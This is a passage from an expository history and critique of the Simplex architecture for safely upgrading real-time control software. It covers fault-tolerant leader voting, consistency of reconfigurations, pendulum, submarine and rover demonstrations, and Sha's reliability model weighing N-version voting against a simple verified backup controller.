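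This delay has to fit within the safety margin. The invented plant of the previous section had to switch at x = 0.81 when one computer checked it every 0.1 seconds. With three computers sampling at that rate, a bad leader could stay in control for 0.2 seconds after a violation, so the switching point would have to move to 2e^(−0.2) − 1, or about 0.64.

Sha and colleagues state three further theorems about the protocol, which they proved in a separate conference paper in March 1995. The group of three can tolerate any number of application-level errors in the complex controller. It can also tolerate active failures, and even malicious behaviour, if they are confined to one computer. If the leader fails, the other two automatically continue as a pair.

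The theorems cover only violations that the voters can detect. They do not cover a mistake in the safety controller, which could affect all three computers if they run the same one, or physical damage to the plant, which Wang and colleagues addressed with RSimplex. Once only two computers remain, there is no third to settle a disagreement between them, and the guarantee against malicious behaviour no longer applies.

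Simplex can also move a module from a failed processor to one that the system administrator has listed as interchangeable with it. Interchangeable processors may differ in speed and memory, so the software must first check that the new one has room for the module. A module that passed the scheduling test on its old processor may fail it on a slower one.

### Sound parts that do not fit together

A system can also fail when each of its parts works as intended. Feiler and Li (1998) pointed out in *Managing inconsistency in reconfigurable systems* that switching in response to an error can leave the system in an inconsistent configuration, a combination of components that do not work together.

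In one laboratory example, two inverted pendulums carried a rod on their tips. Each pendulum had its own controller, and a third program, the coordinator, kept the two aligned by sending them set points five times a second. If a problem arises with one pendulum, its safety controller takes over and keeps it upright but ignores set points. The coordinator keeps sending set points to both pendulums, but only one follows them, so the rod goes out of line. Eventually the coordinator detects the misalignment and switches to its own safety variant.

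Feiler and Li wanted to prevent the misalignment by finding the combinations of controller variants that cause it before the system runs. The two pendulum controllers and the coordinator each have three variants, which makes 27 combinations. In ten of these, the coordinator's baseline or upgrade variant sends set points to at least one safety controller, which ignores them. For each bad combination, the analysis looks for a way back to a good one. In the example, the coordinator should make the healthy pendulum follow the recovering one. The running system can then make that change as soon as the safety controller takes over.

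For this analysis, developers describe what each variant requires of its inputs, what they guarantee about its outputs, and what they assume will happen to those outputs later. A program then follows the connections between components and checks whether the guarantees satisfy the requirements and assumptions. The baseline pendulum controller, for instance, accepts set points only if each is within 5 centimetres of the previous one. A faster coordinator that moved them 8 centimetres at a time might work with an upgraded pendulum controller, but the analysis would reject combining it with the baseline.

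If there are several ways back to a good combination, the system can choose the one that needs the fewest changes or gives up the least performance. It may be unable to make all the changes at the same time, because the programs run at different rates. Feiler and Li rely on the plant's slow response to make a brief mismatch harmless, as long as the changes finish within a time limit.

The developers' descriptions can be incomplete because the decision logic can still catch problems that the analysis misses. But Feiler and Li assume that the components work together when all are running their safety variants. Designers must ensure this for each system, since two safety controllers can each keep a pendulum upright and still let the rod fall.

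## The demonstrations, and Sha's case for a simple backup

By 1995 the team had two prototypes to show visitors, and both balanced an inverted pendulum. The task suits a demonstration because the pendulum needs constant correction and anyone in the room can see it fall.

### Pendulums that visitors could sabotage

In the first prototype, one personal computer moved a small cart back and forth along a track to keep a rod upright. Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it was running and to put in any bug they liked. The offer did not include the operating system.

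As Crenshaw describes it, the complex controller ran only while the pendulum was in a smaller region inside the recoverable one.

The second prototype used three computers, two of which checked the one in control. People could also change the hardware and system software on one machine while the pendulum stayed up, or use root privileges (full administrative control) on that machine to attack the pendulum. An improved machine could take over and control the pendulum better than the other two. The group could also shrink to two computers or one, and grow again, without stopping.

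Letting strangers choose the bugs is a fairer test than letting the builders choose them. But Sha and colleagues give no measurements for either prototype, such as how many bugs people tried, how often the safety controller took over or how far the rod swung. They conclude from the first demonstration that control performance "can only be improved but not degraded", which is too strong a claim even if the pendulum never fell.

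The switching rule guarantees that the safety controller can recover the pendulum, but not that the pendulum is well controlled in the meantime. Suppose the old controller holds the cart still, and a visitor's version keeps the rod upright but lets the cart wander 10 centimetres each way. If that movement stays inside the smaller region, the logic never switches, and control is worse than before. The logic could also test performance, since the 1995 framework allows requirements on measures such as tracking error, but it could react only after the plant had performed badly for a while. The design therefore supports only the claim that a bug in the new controller cannot make the pendulum fall and, with performance checks, cannot keep control poor for long.

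The narrower claim also depends on working sensors. Crenshaw points out that the early prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor, because its logic had no other source for the pendulum's position.

At Illinois, Sha's group made a real pendulum available over the web through a laboratory called Telelab. As Foo describes it, a user submits a control program through a web page, and the program replaces the running one without interrupting control. The user watches the pendulum on streaming video. If the program contains a bug, Telelab detects that control is deteriorating and takes over before the pendulum falls. This suggests that Telelab checked performance in some form, though Foo doesn't give the test.

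Another prototype, built for the US Navy, imitated a submarine. A pump moved a capsule up and down a metal rod in a tank by changing the amount of air in the capsule. According to Crenshaw, the aim was robustness rather than upgrades, and the system used four redundant copies of Simplex. The safety controller was robust but performed badly, while the complex one performed better but occasionally produced faulty commands.

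Crenshaw later applied Simplex to the sensor problem itself. Computer-driven model cars in a university laboratory had been colliding, partly because the camera system located them incorrectly. In trials, the redesigned system identified cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also reported a confidence level for each location, so that other programs could stop a car whose position was uncertain. Stopping is a safe response for a model car but not for a pendulum.

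### Chip-making and fighter software

The 1998 work on chip-making came closer to the factories in Krogh's stories. Seto and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a system for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, in which an electrical discharge breaks up a gas and the fragments react to leave a thin film on a wafer. In the abstract, they do not say whether the reactor was real or simulated, and they give no figures for film quality or avoided downtime. They discuss how Simplex might affect future applications but do not report that a chip factory had adopted it.

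The most ambitious project was INSERT (Incremental Software Evolution for Real-Time Systems), backed by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lockheed Martin worked on it with Carnegie Mellon and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The technology had started at the SEI as a way to tolerate software faults. The plan was to take an algorithm that already worked, wrap it in the INSERT architecture, and add new functions with little testing.

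Calloni, DelPrincipe and colleagues (1999) said in the abstract of *INSERT* that the technology had proved scalable to the avionics software of a major weapon system. They thought a team could even use it to build an aircraft's main flight program from scratch, designing, building and testing in small steps, with a reliable version available at every stage.

A year later they summarised a more modest experiment in *A COTS-based solution for reliable upgrade of legacy systems* (Calloni, DelPrincipe and Littlejohn, 2000). The engineers converted an F-16 algorithm for automated manoeuvring and attack from JOVIAL, an older military programming language, into a graphical design. A tool then generated C++ code, which ran on an ordinary Intel computer with a commercial real-time operating system. In a simulator, the code did exactly what the original specification required.

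This was a test of translated code. The abstract mentions no deliberate bugs and no switch to a safety controller, so the result is weak evidence that Simplex would protect an F-16. Calloni and colleagues also estimate that the approach could save 80 per cent of the original development cost. That comparison favours the new method, because the second team started with the algorithm and specification that the first developers had to create. Neither abstract mentions a test flight or an aircraft in service.

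The pendulum demonstrations were laboratory tests on real equipment and the F-16 work was a simulator test, so neither counts as operational use. The status of the chip-making work is unclear from its published summary, so it can't be counted as operational use either.

### The argument from a limited budget

Sha's 2001 paper made a more general case. Many engineers believed that diversity makes software robust, and Sha asked whether this was still true once the cost of diversity was taken into account. The belief has a long history. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea of checking one computation against a different one to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote about Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. N-version programming and recovery blocks date from the 1970s.

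Sha started from three postulates. The first is that complexity causes bugs. The second is that obvious bugs take little effort to fix, while the last few take a great deal. The third is that every budget is finite, so three teams working on three versions each get a third of the effort.

Complexity here means logical complexity, which is roughly the number of cases someone has to check to verify a program. It differs from the number of steps the program takes to run, so a program can run for hours and still be easy to verify. Reusing a component that engineers have already verified adds no logical complexity.

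The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, turn the postulates into a formula. The probability that a program runs without failure for a time t is

R = exp(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. For a mission of fixed length, the units can be chosen so that this becomes R = exp(−C/E). With C = 1, an effort of 10 gives a reliability of 0.905. Another 10 units of effort raise it to 0.951, and 10 more only to 0.967, as the second postulate requires.

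Now suppose that there are 10 units to spend. Three separate versions get 3.33 each, and each has a reliability of r = exp(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote succeeds if at least two of them work. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

3r² − 2r³ = 0.833.

Voting raises reliability from 0.741 to 0.833, but this doesn't make up for the loss from splitting the budget. A single version developed with the whole budget would have reached 0.905.

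Recovery blocks do better in this model because they need only one good version, provided that a perfect test recognises a bad result. A system with three full versions then fails only if all three do, so its reliability is 1 − (1 − r)³, or 0.983. Sha's proposal keeps the test but replaces the alternatives with one much simpler backup. If the backup has a complexity of 0.1 and gets half the budget, its reliability is exp(−0.02), or 0.980. The full version, with the other half, has a reliability of 0.819. The chance that both fail is about 0.0036, so the pair's reliability is 0.996.

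| Arrangement, with a total effort of 10 | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Three full versions, majority vote | 0.833 |
| One full version | 0.905 |
| Two full versions, perfect check | 0.967 |
| Three full versions, perfect check | 0.983 |
| One full version and a simple backup, perfect check | 0.996 |

How much of this comes from simplicity? Two full versions with a perfect check already cut the chance of failure from 9.5 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Making the second version simple cuts it further, to 0.36 per cent. Simplicity matters a great deal, then, but only if the check works. Suppose it catches a fraction c of the full version's failures. The reliability becomes

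0.819 + 0.181 × c × 0.980.

The result is 0.979 if the check catches nine failures in ten, but 0.908 if it catches half, which is barely better than a single version with no backup. If the check catches fewer than about 48 per cent, spending the money on the single version would give a better result. The formula also leaves out the cost of developing the check.

A perfect check is hard to justify assuming for most software, because a program that recognises every wrong answer would often be as hard to write as the original. The assumption is more reasonable for control software, because the decision logic only has to check whether the plant is still in the recoverable region, without working out the right command.

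In the formula, a three-version vote is more reliable than a single version once effort exceeds about 22, the point at which both succeed in about 95.6 per cent of missions. Foo's report that a single version performs better "nearly all the time", even with independent failures, is true only below that point. At an effort of 100, a single version fails in 1 per cent of missions and the vote in about 0.26 per cent. Nobody can measure effort in these units, but an engineer can estimate reliability, and a flight-control program that failed in 4 per cent of flights would never be certified. The systems that most need protection are therefore in the range where the model predicts that voting is more reliable, which weakens the case against it.

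The argument against voting there is that it assumes the versions fail independently. Foo notes that engineers have no method to ensure this and no reliable way to measure the effect when failures coincide, and adds that DO-178B, the US aviation guidance on software, discourages N-version programming. If several versions fail on the same difficult input, the extra reliability largely disappears. The simple backup has a similar problem, because the 0.996 also assumes that it fails independently of the full version. The best argument for the backup is that engineers can verify it thoroughly, and if it almost never fails, the two programs can rarely fail together.

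The 0.996 is the probability that the system meets its critical requirements, possibly with the backup in control. But the probability of full performance throughout falls from 0.905 to 0.819, because the complex program received only half the budget. That reduction is easy to accept for an aircraft, but it may not be for a factory where a failure means losing a few hours' output.

### Deciding what the backup has to do

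The argument works only if engineers can separate safety requirements from performance requirements. The lecture slides use power steering as an example. The driver must be able to steer even if the power fails, so the car keeps a mechanical link between the wheel and the tyres. The motor makes steering easier, which is desirable but not critical.

Sha's own software example, as Foo reports it, is sorting a list. In it, engineers can verify bubble sort, a simple and slow method, but not the faster quicksort, so they run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. Bubble sort confirms the order in one quick pass if the list is already sorted, and otherwise sorts it slowly. The result is correct either way, and usually fast. Quicksort still needs some protection around it, because bubble sort cannot restore an item that a faulty quicksort deleted, and it never runs if quicksort never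 finishes.

Sha calls this approach forward recovery. A recovery block can go back to a saved state and try again, but a controller cannot put a falling pendulum back where it was a second ago. It has to work from the current, flawed state towards a good one, as feedback control does all the time. Foo's slides list Ethernet as another example of this pattern. Ethernet networks allow occasional collisions and resend the messages, since this is easier than preventing every collision.

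Sha wanted the safety side to be simple at every level, with classical controllers, a minimal operating system kernel and well-established fault-tolerant hardware. The complex side could use commercial operating systems, standard industrial hardware and hard-to-verify methods, including neural networks. A factory where uptime matters more than safety could run both sides on standard equipment.

Sha's most impressive example was the Boeing 777. Its flight-control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747, which can serve as the simple, proven backup. A cautious manufacturer thus found such a pairing worth having, but the 777 has so many other protections that we can't tell from it how much the pairing contributes. Each of its three control channels contains three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, a hardware version of the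 diversity Sha was questioning. In *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, Boeing's engineer Yeh (1998) also describes triple redundancy in the electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths.

### Neural networks in the complex role

In 1993 the Carnegie Mellon group planned to put a neural network in the complex role. A recent Italian study, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), did this on a pendulum and a small rover. A preprint with the same title came out in September 2025 (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). The later version, published in an engineering journal, adds a comparison with earlier designs and a longer discussion, but it reports the same experiments and measurements, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

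Each machine uses a single circuit board divided by a hypervisor, software that lets isolated operating systems share one computer. The engineers treat one part, where the neural network runs on Linux, as untrustworthy. The other part holds the safety controller and the decision logic, and only this part can command the motors. Three members of the team disclose that they hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

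The pendulum is rotary, with a motor that turns a horizontal arm and a rod that stands on the arm's end. The network has only 769 adjustable parameters, and the team trained it in simulation by an evolutionary method that kept the better half of 50 candidates in each of 250 generations. The decision logic uses Seto and Sha's largest ellipsoid. It switches to the safety controller when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after xᵀPx falls below 0.1. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

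In the run that Nesti and colleagues show, someone gives the rod a strong push. The network drives it towards instability, the safety controller takes over and steadies it, and the network then resumes control. Across 10,000 measurements, computing xᵀPx took at most 0.4 microseconds. The full trip to the network and back took up to 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds within which the controller needs a new command.

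Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their logic does not look a full period ahead, so one bad command could in principle carry the rod beyond recovery. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent and found no point on the ellipsoid's edge from which the safety controller failed. These are good reasons to expect the pendulum to stay up, but they do not prove that it will.

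The rover drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide. Its network receives three distances from a laser scanner and chooses a speed and a rate of turn. The team set three safety zones by experiment, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of computing an ellipsoid. The safety controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the first zone and 1 metre per second in the second. In the third it stops the rover, and a person has to approve the restart.

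The team tested the zones ahead of the rover by commanding it to drive towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the limits slowed it in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the stop command followed within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, they simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output. The rover weaved along the corridor while the safety controller repeatedly limited its speed, but it reached the end without an emergency stop.

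The ordinary run reveals less about Simplex. The network's output normally cannot exceed 1 metre per second, so the two speed limits had no effect. The team also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in such a narrow corridor. They show individual runs without a count of trials or a comparison with the safety controller switched off, so readers cannot tell how many crashes it prevented.

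The rover also shows that keeping the trusted side simple can be hard. The pendulum's safety controller ran on a small real-time operating system and needed one processor core. The rover's safety controller needed two cores, plus a stripped-down Linux and ROS 2, a large software toolkit for robots. Nesti and colleagues found that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is intricate. Sha had wanted software like that on the complex side, where a mistake would not matter.
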